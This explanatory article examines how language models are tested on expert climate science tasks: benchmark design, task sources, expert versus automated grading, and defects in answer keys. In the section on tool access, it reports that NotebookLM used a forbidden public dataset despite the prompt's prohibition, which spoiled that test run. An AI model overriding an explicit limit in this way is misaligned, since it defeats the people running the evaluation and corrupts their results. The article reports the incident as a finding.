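# Testing language models on expert climate science tasks, and who should grade them

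## How language models are tested on climate science

Language models answer climate questions for the public, summarise research and write code that analyses climate data. Researchers measure and compare how well models do this using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some tasks can be scored against an answer key. For the rest, someone has to read the model's response and judge its quality, which in climate science often takes more knowledge than an educated non-specialist has.

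CLINB is a benchmark that Google DeepMind and a group of climate scientists built from questions real people had put to a climate chatbot. One question was about impact attribution studies of extreme weather, which estimate how much climate change contributed to the consequences of an event, such as how many deaths in a heatwave would not have happened in a cooler world. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 instead wrote a comprehensive answer about event attribution, which estimates how much likelier climate change made the heatwave itself. A reader who didn't know the difference would probably not notice the mistake. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of the model's main weakness, misreading the question, though its answers otherwise rated among the best for depth and references. The example comes from an informal summary of an automated judge's notes,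 so it doesn't show how often the model misreads questions.

Domain experts are scarce, and their time is expensive. They have research training in the specific part of climate science being tested. Non-specialist graders lack that training, though they may be well educated and well informed. CLINB had six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with lead roles in major assessment reports. They could check the work but could not produce enough data, so the project recruited 40 more researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs. Even then, an automated judge decided 4,147 comparisons between answers, and the senior scientists decided 72.

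### What climate scientists work with

The raw material is observations from weather stations, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites. They cover the planet unevenly and carry errors, a problem that ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis traces through the whole record, satellite era included. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation.)

Reanalysis is the standard way to fill gaps in weather observations. Scientists rerun a modern weather model over the past. At each step, the model makes a short forecast, and the system blends it with the available observations, weighting each by its expected error. Because the model contains the physics of the atmosphere, a measurement in one place also corrects the estimates for nearby places that had no instrument. The result is a consistent record with a value for every point and hour. The best-known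 reanalysis is ERA5, which reaches back to 1940 at a resolution of roughly 30 km, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). Its successor, ERA6, is due in 2027. Several benchmarks use ERA5 as their answer key. It is very good for this purpose, but where instruments were scarce, its values depend heavily on a model, and a new version can change them.

Climate models instead simulate how the climate responds to greenhouse gases and other influences, including under conditions that nobody has observed. To run a model into the future, scientists must first assume how much humanity will emit. This assumption is called a scenario, and it is not a forecast. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks dozens of modelling centres to run the same experiments on the same scenarios, in cycles of six to eight years, so that researchers can compare the results.

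The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) then assesses this research as a whole. Two United Nations bodies created the panel in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Its authors are volunteers who review published papers; the panel does no research of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce emissions. Author teams use defined terms to state how certain each finding is (IPCC fact sheet, 2024).

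IPCC reports are the closest thing climate science has to an agreed answer, but they go out of date. The physical-science volume of the sixth assessment dates from 2021. In October 2026 governments were considering four timetables for the seventh assessment, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists April 2028 as the earliest date in any of them for the next physical-science volume. Governments have since postponed the decision to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Answer keys based on IPCC reports will therefore rely on the sixth assessment for some time, even as new research is published.

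### Why outsiders miss the errors

Most climate figures can't be interpreted without knowing their baseline, dataset and region. The global average temperature in 2025 was 1.47°C above that of 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate, according to ECMWF's *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*. In the same data, 2025 was only 0.59°C above the 1991–2020 average, according to Ara's *2025 was the third warmest year on the planet since records began* (2026). The Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis*, which uses a different dataset and a 1961–1990 baseline, gives 1.05°C. For Europe alone, the figure is 1.17°C above the 1991–2020 average, about twice the global 0.59°C.

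All four numbers are correct, but a model that pairs one with the wrong baseline can be off by almost 0.9 degrees without the sentence sounding wrong.

The averaging period also matters. The years 2023 to 2025 together averaged more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, but the Paris Agreement limit concerns long-term warming, which ECMWF puts at about 1.4°C. An answer that uses the three-year average to declare the limit already broken is therefore wrong, even though the figure is correct. A year's rank can also be slightly uncertain. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate*, which aligns eight global datasets on a common period, places 2025 between second and third warmest, effectively level with 2023.

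Emissions scenarios are even easier to get wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, trace the history of the best-known high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5. The 8.5 is a change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, but some readers mistake it for degrees. Under RCP8.5, the IPCC's fifth assessment projected 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100. The sixth assessment used newer climate models and projected 4.4°C under the successor scenario, SSP5-8.5. In April 2026, scientists published new scenarios, the highest of which reaches about 3.3°C in 2100, because cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions have made the old high end implausible.

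So an answer written today that gives 4.4°C for a very high-emissions future may be quoting the IPCC accurately. But it is wrong if it adds that the world is heading there under "business as usual", and it would have been wrong before 2026 too. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long led work on these scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome. Some research papers had described it that way, so a non-specialist grader who looked up the number would find it confirmed and could find the wrong description confirmed too.

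Questions about particular places combine these conditions. *SimulRAG* (2025), which presents a method that lets a language model consult a scientific simulator, includes many test questions of this kind. An example is the temperature of Suresnes in 2050 under a named scenario, with stated percentage increases in carbon dioxide and methane. The right answer changes with the year and the scenario, and nobody can check it by eye.

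A model can also estimate average warming well but get the regional pattern wrong. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 how much land temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, point by point across the globe. The model's average, 0.96°C, was close to the 1.05°C in ERA5, but its regional pattern of warming had almost no correlation with the one in ERA5.

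Answers can also name the wrong version of a climate model. One CLINB question asked about the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a well-known collection of runs of a single American climate model. Its atmospheric component is CAM5, but some candidate answers named the older CAM4. According to notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced while drafting the grading criteria, the answer with the most votes contained this mistake. Most of the votes in CLINB came from people with research training, which suggests that academic degrees alone do not determine who can spot a fault.

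### Questions, rubrics and judges

The answer to a closed-form question is a choice, a number or a short phrase that a grader can check against a key. These questions are easy to mark, and different graders give nearly the same marks. An open-ended question asks for free text, so graders have to judge its quality. Some benchmarks use both types. ClimaBench, from *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026), has true/false, single-choice, multiple-choice, open-ended and reasoning questions. On the reasoning questions, it scores the steps separately from the final answer, since a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

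To make judgements of free text more consistent, researchers write a rubric, which lists what a good answer to one question must contain and which errors count against it. In CLINB's rubric for a question on modelling climate risk, an answer reaches the top band on one criterion only if it discusses data gaps, model limits and uncertainty in detail. A brief, generic remark about uncertainty earns 5 or 6 out of 10. The rubric alerts graders who might not have thought to look for this discussion, but they must still recognise whether what it says about model limits is sound.

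A language model can also serve as an automated judge, grading other models' answers with or without a rubric. It can read thousands of answers in the time a scientist needs for a few, but it has its own biases, including a tendency to favor style over substance.

Human or machine, graders often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. Researchers call this pairwise comparison, and they usually turn the results into Elo scores, a system that chess made familiar. If one system's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the share of comparisons it should win is

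P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so P is 1/1.56, or 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives 91%. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8.

This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its predictions. An Elo score therefore ranks answers against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them is good. If all the answers were equally shallow, one could still come first. The formula also assumes that preferences line up in a single order, but graders can, for example, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Huebscher and colleagues found signs of such cycles, or of simple uncertainty, on most of their questions. Precise ratings also require many comparisons. Because experts are scarce, the senior scientists made only 72, which left a margin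 of error of more than 110 points either way on every system's rating, compared with about 19 for the automated judge.

When several people grade the same answers, researchers also report inter-rater agreement. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement among graders by the disagreement expected if all their marks were shuffled at random among the answers, then subtract the result from one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On a numerical scale, a 2 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for three educated raters per answer and describes their agreement as medium.

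Low agreement between graders suggests that individual marks are noisy. Graders can also agree because they lack the same knowledge, so high agreement is weaker evidence of accurate marking than it seems. For example, three people who have never heard of impact attribution could give the same high mark to an answer about the wrong kind of attribution.

### Stronger models, and help for their graders

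Most studies of language models on climate questions date from 2023 to 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. Bulian and colleagues collected their main results in autumn 2023, from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. By December 2026 the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, with tools. Error rates from 2023, or even 2025, are therefore a poor guide to current models. Findings about human graders should stay useful for longer, because people have not improved as quickly.

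The gap between the two is the subject of a research field called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. In practice, it means helping graders judge work they could not judge alone. The help can be a second model that points out faults, as in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), or a debate in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. A rubric from leading scientists is another form of help, because the scientists set the criteria once and a machine applies them many times.

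There is some evidence that such help works. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and they did much better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Those questions were multiple-choice, though, so the answers could be checked against a key. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers about climate, each with a deliberate fault. A majority of the three raters caught 77% of the faults when they saw a model's critique of the answer and 60% when they did not, a difference of about five faults.

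Graders who get help from a model are more likely to defer to it when they should not if they believe it knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises this risk for evaluators without domain expertise, and most of the people available to grade climate science tasks lack that expertise.

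## Which tasks a climate benchmark should contain

A benchmark score measures only the kind of work in the benchmark. A model could answer every question about cloud physics correctly and still write poor advice on flood defences, and careful grading of the cloud answers would not reveal the poor advice.

Climate benchmarks take their questions from several places, each with its own bias. Textbooks supply questions with settled answers, which are easy to mark, but they leave out recent research and most practical work. ClimaQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks. Bulian and colleagues took some of their questions from search trends and some from myths that climate sceptics repeat. Search trends show what many people want to know, usually in simple terms. Myths test whether a model resists a false premise, which is a small part of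 expert work. Assessment reports cover the field broadly, but someone has to turn their paragraphs into questions. Operational services, such as those that issue drought outlooks, supply tasks that people do for a living, but each service covers only its own products.

Chatbot logs, which seem the most natural source of tasks and were the starting point for CLINB, contain exam questions and coursework as well as questions asked out of curiosity. In one large public log, a user pasted in a multiple-choice exam question on water management, and another submitted a university exercise on fitting curves to 180 monthly carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa.

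### What people ask chatbots, and what ClimaQA covers

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared 6,070 queries that people typed into chatbots with 3,083 ClimaQA questions. Half of the queries came from ClimateQ&A, a specialised climate chatbot for the French public. The rest came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of conversations with general-purpose models. A language model had picked out the conversations about climate. They kept only the opening message of each conversation. For comparison, they added 1,023 questions from four climate forums on Reddit, 7,476 science news articles and 18,889 paragraphs from the IPCC's sixth assessment. They also used three smaller collections to build the list of topics.

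The researchers classified each text by topic, by intent (what the user wants to achieve) and by form (the shape of the expected answer). A model first proposed 10,730 topic labels without a preset list. Models then merged the near-duplicates under six settings, which left between 170 and 722 topics, and the researchers condensed these by hand to 25. Intent and form each had a fixed list of 29 types, plus nine catch-all categories. The intents include fact lookup, causal reasoning and general advice, and the forms include a single value, a short paragraph and a list. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then gave each text up to three labels per dimension, in order of relevance. When a text has three labels, they count for 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of it, in that order.

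Adding up these weights gives each dataset a profile, for example its share of questions on each of the 25 topics. The study compares two profiles, *p* and *q*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

Identical profiles give 1, and profiles with no topic in common give 0. The score can be fairly high even when a benchmark omits much of what users ask about. If users split their questions evenly between science and policy and a benchmark contains only science, the similarity is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71.

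The three sets of chatbot queries covered very similar topics, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, but ClimaQA's topics were quite different. The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than in users' queries. Climate policy, governance and finance made up around 15% of users' queries, but ClimaQA had almost nothing on them or on the energy transition. Fact lookup accounted for about 60% of ClimaQA, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users mostly needed paragraphs and lists, while ClimaQA mostly required single values, brief statements and multiple-choice answers. The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so ClimaQA's narrow choice of topics doesn't explain them.

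Liu and colleagues conclude that current climate benchmarks systematically fail to match what users need. Their data support a narrower claim, because ClimaQA is the only benchmark in the comparison. They split it into an expert-checked part and a larger synthetic part, but the same method produced both, so the close agreement between them is little evidence about other benchmarks. CLINB, which came out four months earlier and uses questions from real users, would presumably have scored much better. *ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general complaint some support. It describes existing work as largely confined to simple question answering and offers a benchmark of research tasks instead.

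The labels are another weak point. GPT-5-mini labelled a sample ClimaQA question about how a large increase in aerosol emissions would affect the atmosphere's radiative balance as fact lookup. It labelled another, about how lower supersaturation would affect the number of cloud droplets, as causal reasoning. Both ask for the effect of a change in conditions, but only the first was multiple choice, which may have influenced the label. Liu and colleagues had people check the labelling, and two examples can't show how common such inconsistencies are. Still, the 40-point gap in fact lookup is less secure than the 63-point gap in topic, because a question about aerosols is hard to mistake for one about carbon taxes.

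The researchers also recommend the IPCC's sixth assessment as a source of benchmark questions because its topics match those of users, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.88. This match covers only topics. IPCC paragraphs are not requests, so the researchers put all of them in the catch-all category for both intent and form. A benchmark built from them could cover the right subjects but test only fact lookup.

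Most importantly for expert tasks, these queries come from the public, and few of the people asking were trying to do climate research. The queries show what a climate chatbot should handle, and a benchmark for that purpose should contain far more policy, advice and explanation than ClimaQA does. But how often people ask a question is a poor guide to how much expertise it takes to answer.

### What climate scientists use models for

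Much of the AI used in climate science is not a language model, so successful AI forecasts are not evidence that a chatbot knows climate science. In *Experts*, Tandon (2026) asked ten specialists how their fields use AI. Those who discussed forecasting described systems that learn from weather data and repeatedly predict the next few hours, up to two weeks ahead. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office said that climate projections are harder because they concern conditions outside the observational record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Climate Scientists Use Artificial Intelligence?* also describes most of the AI that climate scientists use as this kind of machine learning rather than generative AI.

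Accounts of how scientists use language models repeatedly mention code. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, puts code first in his essay *The AI-Augmented Scientist*, which Skeptical Science reposted in March 2026. He also has models clean and merge datasets, draw graphs and build interactive websites. *Seven Ways to Use LLMs in the Earth and Space Sciences* (Camporeale and Bortnik, 2026) lists code, data analysis, visualisation and literature synthesis. The National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Conscious use of AI* also lists code, along with summarising reports and drafting presentations.

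Some of this coding is now on a large scale. Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language, for conventional processors, and some groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating theirs. In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports that AI agents quickly translated a full ocean model into a modern framework that runs on graphics processors, without compromising the physics. He writes that six months earlier he had not been fully aware that agents could do such things. He could not have learned this from a benchmark of textbook questions.

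Hausfather is less impressed with models as reviewers of research. He finds them good for an overview of an unfamiliar topic, but less thorough on topics he knows well, partly because they can't read paywalled journals. He sees a bigger weakness in assessment, the kind of work the IPCC does, where experts must decide how much weight each source deserves. Shortly before writing the essay, he worked with Google DeepMind on a tool that leaves scientists in charge of that judgement. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool.

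A more recent test with newer models partly supports him. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools against a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Of the review's 102 articles, 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. Given all 102, the tools correctly identified the 18, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Two specialists then scored the tools' syntheses without knowing which tool had written which, and found them largely accurate but short on insight. One specialist had led the original review, so he knew the literature unusually well but may also have preferred his own reading of it.

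Al Kalbani and colleagues scored finding, interpreting and synthesising articles separately, so their study can show which step of a review goes wrong. A single score for the finished text would have hidden the problem with passing mentions.

None of these accounts gives frequencies, as Liu and colleagues do for the public. Hausfather calls himself unusual among climate scientists because his employer strongly encourages him to use AI. A survey counting the tasks that researchers in each field delegate to models would be a better basis for an expert benchmark than any of the evidence above. Until there is one, a benchmark that claims to measure expert work should at least include data analysis and the weighing of conflicting studies, since the scientists who describe their own use repeatedly mention both.

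### Tasks from a forecasting service

Expert tasks can also come from what a working climate service produces. Forecasts for the coming weeks and months often arrive as maps, which an adviser has to turn into guidance for, say, a farmer or a grid operator. *S2SSERVICEBENCH* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten products of an operational climate service, including outlooks for drought, tropical cyclones, crop yields and wind energy. Experts selected more than 150 cases. Each case yields tasks at three levels, about 500 in total.

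At the first level, the model reads the map and fills in short fields, such as the region affected or the risk category. The scoring allows numbers a 5% tolerance, and an automated judge decides whether place names match. At the second level, the model writes guidance that someone could act on, and at the third, a strategic assessment. The automated judge marks these reports from 0 to 5 on six criteria:

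- how well they fit the place and sector
- whether the measures are concrete
- whether they state triggers and timing
- whether they agree with the map
- whether they are feasible
- how they handle uncertainty

The average mark divided by five gives the score, so every result lies between 0 and 1.

| Model | Reading the map | Guidance for action | Strategic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
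| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Grok-4 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All of these models are well behind the best of December 2026, but the pattern in their scores still matters. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.16 at reading drought maps but 0.83 for its drought guidance, and the judge gave that guidance 3.7 out of 5 for agreement with the map. For tropical cyclones, the scores were 0.14 and 0.76. Li and colleagues conclude from the high marks for agreement with the evidence that GPT-5.2 generally stays close to the maps, and that its main problems are with timing, feasibility and uncertainty. They may be right, since map reading is scored much more strictly than guidance and the two may depend on different parts of a map. But it is hard to see how a model that so often fails to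 extract the basic facts could base sound guidance on them, and an automated judge that rewards plausible drought advice would give the same scores.

At the third level, GPT-5.2 scored zero for concrete measures in every tropical cyclone case, though it had averaged 4.96 out of 5 on that criterion at the second level. Li and colleagues treat this as a collapse in planning ability. But the model may have left out measures because the task didn't appear to require them, which would be a reasonable reading if the third-level instructions called for an analysis of the storm pattern.

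Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus web search and a standard set of planning tools. Both models got slightly better at reading maps and worse at writing guidance. On strategic assessment, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.51 to 0.56 and Claude fell from 0.42 to 0.34. Part of Claude's fall came from extreme precipitation, where its score dropped from 0.54 to exactly zero, which looks more like a technical failure than worse advice.

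Despite these problems, S2SServiceBench is closer to professional work than a textbook quiz is. Its tasks have a recognisable user, and a model can fail them in ways that would matter to that user.

### What a task has to specify

A task should name its audience and set a length for the answer. One ClimateQ&A user asked "what is the problem with biowaste management". A city engineer and a school pupil would need very different answers, and graders can't tell from the question which of them asked it. GPT-5-mini labelled it as calling for both a short paragraph and a list. Two graders who imagine different readers will give the same answer different marks, and they will appear to disagree about the science. Length matters because a 1,000-word answer can cover more of a rubric than a 150-word one, and without a limit graders have to decide for themselves whether to reward the extra coverage.

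The purpose needs the same care, as one of Hausfather's experiments shows. He wanted to know how much of the uncertainty about warming by 2100 comes from the carbon cycle and how much from climate sensitivity, which is how strongly temperature responds to a given change in the Earth's energy balance. He asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to find out with FaIR, a small climate model. The agent planned for about seven minutes, then wrote the code and ran the simulations in two and a half minutes. Strangely, varying climate sensitivity alone gave a range of warming 122% as wide as varying everything.

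Hausfather traced this to his own prompt, which had asked for a "concentration/forcing driven" run. In FaIR these are separate options. He had meant to fix greenhouse gas concentrations wherever possible, but Claude fixed the forcing, the total change imposed on the Earth's energy balance. FaIR's settings are tuned to match past warming, so high-sensitivity versions also have stronger aerosol cooling. Fixing the forcing removed that offset and made the range too wide. With concentrations fixed instead, the range was slightly narrower than the full one, as he had expected.

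A grader could fairly call the first run either a correct answer to an ambiguous request or a failure to ask what Hausfather meant. Climate modelling and judgement are both worth testing, but in separate tasks. The description of a modelling task should state which quantity to hold fixed, while the rubric for a judgement task should give credit for asking the user to clarify.

Access to tools can change a score more than the choice of model does. Al Kalbani and colleagues had two coding agents search for the 102 Spanish plume articles, with and without a university library login. OpenAI's Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. Part of the gap without the login arose because the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests but let Codex in. Each agent made only one run per condition, so the exact figures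 could shift, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 15 to 79. A benchmark also has to keep the answer key out of reach, and telling a model not to use it may not be enough. Google's NotebookLM used the review's public dataset in its search although the prompt had forbidden it, and the researchers had to discard the result.

Finally, each task needs a cutoff date for the research that counts. Hausfather helped develop a rubric for climate questions, including what would happen to global temperatures if carbon dioxide emissions stopped. Models often answered that significant further warming was already on the way, which is an older view. More recent research finds that there would be close to none. Even a simple lookup can depend on the date. Another ClimateQ&A user asked for the global warming potential of the refrigerant R-454C, which is its warming effect relative to that of the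 same mass of carbon dioxide. The answer depends on the comparison period, usually 100 years, and on which IPCC report supplies the values, so an answer key with a single number would mark some correct answers wrong.

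## Problems with a known or calculable answer

Good prose can't raise the score on a closed-form question, such as one that asks for a wind speed or an average July temperature. Before marking begins, though, experts still have to choose sound problems, solve them correctly and decide how close an answer must be to count as right. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because a score based on a faulty answer key looks as precise as one based on a correct key.

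### Turning one textbook problem into many

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *ATMOSSCI-BENCH* from graduate-level problems in atmospheric dynamics, atmospheric physics, hydrology, geophysics and physical oceanography. They took the problems from course materials at their university and had experts in atmospheric science replace the numbers with variables. The experts set a minimum, maximum and step size for each variable and wrote rules linking variables, such as requiring one value to stay below another. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted a short program for each problem to solve it for any permitted values, and the experts checked and corrected the program.

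An invented template shows what this involves. Well away from the equator, and above the layer of air that friction slows, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure. The push from high towards low pressure balances the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this the geostrophic wind, and its speed is

V = (1 / (ρ × f)) × (Δp / Δn)

Here ρ is the density of the air and Δp/Δn is the pressure gradient, the change in pressure per unit of distance. The Coriolis parameter, *f*, measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, which is zero at the equator and strongest at the poles. Suppose the density is 1.2 kg/m³ and the pressure changes by 4 hPa over 300 km at latitude 45°, where *f* is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second. The gradient is 400 Pa over 300,000 m, or 0.00133 Pa/m, and the wind speed is 0.00133 / (1.2 × 1.03 × 10⁻⁴), about 10.8 m/s.

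To make this a template, an expert might allow latitudes from 30° to 60°, pressure differences from 2 to 8 hPa and distances from 200 to 600 km. Each range is reasonable, but together they allow 8 hPa over 200 km at 30°, which gives about 46 m/s, well above hurricane force. The template therefore needs a cap on wind speed. The latitude range matters too, because *f* approaches zero near the equator and the formula then gives unrealistically strong winds. A programmer could write the solver without knowing that these limits are needed.

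Software produces the wrong options by swapping two variables in the calculation, altering one of them, or drawing new values for all of them. If none of these gives a valid option, it doubles, triples or quadruples the right answer. In the invented problem, a student could easily use the value of *f* for latitude 30° by mistake and get 15.2 m/s. Swapping works less well here. Density and *f* are multiplied together, so swapping them leaves the answer at 10.8 m/s, while swapping the 4 and the 300 gives a wind of about 60,000 m/s.

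Some of the real options have similar weaknesses. One question asks how much sunlight reaches Jupiter, with made-up values for the Sun's size and temperature. The options are 44, 88, 132 and 4,229 watts per square metre. 88 and 132 are exactly two and three times the correct answer, 44, so anyone who knew the fallback rule could pick it without doing any physics.

OpenAI's o3-mini still got this question wrong. It used the correct equations but was off by a factor of 100 when squaring a number, so it arrived at about 4,400 and chose 4,229. A scientist would probably have noticed the mistake, since the Earth receives only about 1,360 watts per square metre and Jupiter is five times as far from the Sun.

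### Scores and changed numbers

The main test has 67 templates with ten versions each, which makes 670 questions with four options. More than half are about atmospheric dynamics. Li and colleagues compared four types of model:

| Type of model | Range of scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length | 70.9–89.1% | o3-mini |
| General instruction-following models | 18.5–64.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
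| Models specialised in mathematics | 24.6–58.4% | Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
| Models specialised in climate or earth science | 20.2–34.9% | GeoGPT |

The weakest models did no better than random guessing, which would score 25%. GeoGPT, which specialises in earth science, scored 34.9%, while the general model it was built on scored 57.0%. In 44% of the errors that Li and colleagues examined, GeoGPT started reasonably but then lapsed into nonsense or endless repetition.

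Templates can also help detect memorised answers. A model trained on the original problem and its solution should do better with the original numbers than with new ones. Four reasoning models answered 30 versions of every template, and all four scored higher on the originals than on average across the new versions. The differences were small, at 0.6, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations. On the main test, o3-mini's standard deviation was about three percentage points, or roughly two questions out of 67. Only the largest difference, for the model QwQ-32B, was statistically significant, and one such result among four models is weak evidence of memorisation.

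Li and colleagues nevertheless list sensitivity to changed numbers as a main finding and suggest that the models may be matching patterns rather than reasoning. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) created 1,730 variants of their own textbook problems with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording. No model did significantly worse on either kind. They detected no benefit from having seen the problems, but don't claim to rule out a small one.

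### Taking the options away

The later version of AtmosSci-Bench also has 391 open-ended questions, divided into 597 parts, which it grades in up to three steps. First, a program extracts the number from the answer, converts the units and accepts anything within 5% of the key. If that fails, algebra software checks whether the answer and the key are equivalent expressions. Finally, GPT-4o-mini judges any answer that neither program accepted. This step can accept correct answers that the software missed. For example, the algebra software rejected a molar mass of 28.72 g/mol, though the key was 28.71, because the model had also given the value in kilograms.

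The grading depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini. For o3-mini's answers, the two programs accepted 134 parts, and GPT-4o-mini judged another 461, of which it accepted 54. Li and colleagues report that its verdicts matched those of human graders about 93% of the time. This offers limited reassurance, because GPT-4o-mini rejected 88% of the parts it judged, and a judge that rejected everything might have agreed with the humans almost as often.

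Scores on the open-ended questions were much lower. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 36.6%, and o3-mini fell from 89.1% on the multiple-choice test to 33.8%. But the open-ended test used different questions, mostly about hydrology, so the drop doesn't show how much the answer options had helped.

Ran and colleagues compared the two formats directly by giving models the same 670 multiple-choice questions with the options hidden and requiring each model to write a program that calculated the answer to within 5%. They also adjusted the multiple-choice scores for guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, an observed score *p* means it knows about (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers, so a score of 80.1% becomes 73.5%.

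| Model | With options | Adjusted for guessing | Calculated, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% |

Even when Ran and colleagues accepted errors of up to 20%, the adjusted multiple-choice scores were 20 to 39 percentage points higher than the scores for calculated answers. Having to write code explains little of this gap for the stronger models, which did about equally well with and without code on a separate set of problems.

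Faulty answer keys explain part of the gap between the multiple-choice and calculated scores. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 templates as defective. Removing them raised the calculated scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, which left a gap of 12 to 27 points. When a model's result wasn't among the options, the model often picked the nearest one. It could therefore be marked correct after a wrong calculation, or after a right calculation when the key was faulty.

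One worked example in the paper by Li and colleagues is a faulty question. A ship sails north at 18.7 km/h, and the pressure increases towards the northwest by 90.1 Pa per km. The task is to find how fast the pressure is changing at a nearby island, given that the pressure on board "decreases at a rate of –606.9 Pa/h". Sailing north takes the ship towards higher pressure, which on its own would add about 1,191 Pa per hour. If the pressure on board is falling by 607 Pa per hour, the pressure at the island must be falling by about 1,798. The answer key gives 584.5, which is right only if the quoted phrase means that the pressure on board is rising.

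The model o3-mini did the ordinary calculation and got –1,797, which was not among the options. It then made up a units error that gave roughly –4,900, and chose –4,922. This is better described as a correct calculation followed by a bad guess about what the examiner wanted, though Li and colleagues classify it as misunderstanding the question.

The pressure gradient in this question is also unrealistic. It is nearly 70 times the gradient in the invented wind problem and, with the same density and latitude, would produce a geostrophic wind of more than 700 m/s. The permitted ranges were supposed to exclude such cases.

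These defects make high scores hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 37 of the 670 multiple-choice questions, but 190 questions came from flagged templates, so it must have chosen the official answer to at least 153 of those. Near the top of the scale, a better score may partly reflect skill at guessing the official answer.

### When the best models reach the ceiling

Ran and colleagues wrote variants of problems from their own benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench. It has 436 problems from 13 textbooks, and models have to answer every problem by writing code. The reference answers come from the textbooks where possible. Otherwise, three leading models must independently reach the same answer, which a person then checks. The researchers also removed ambiguous and physically impossible problems.

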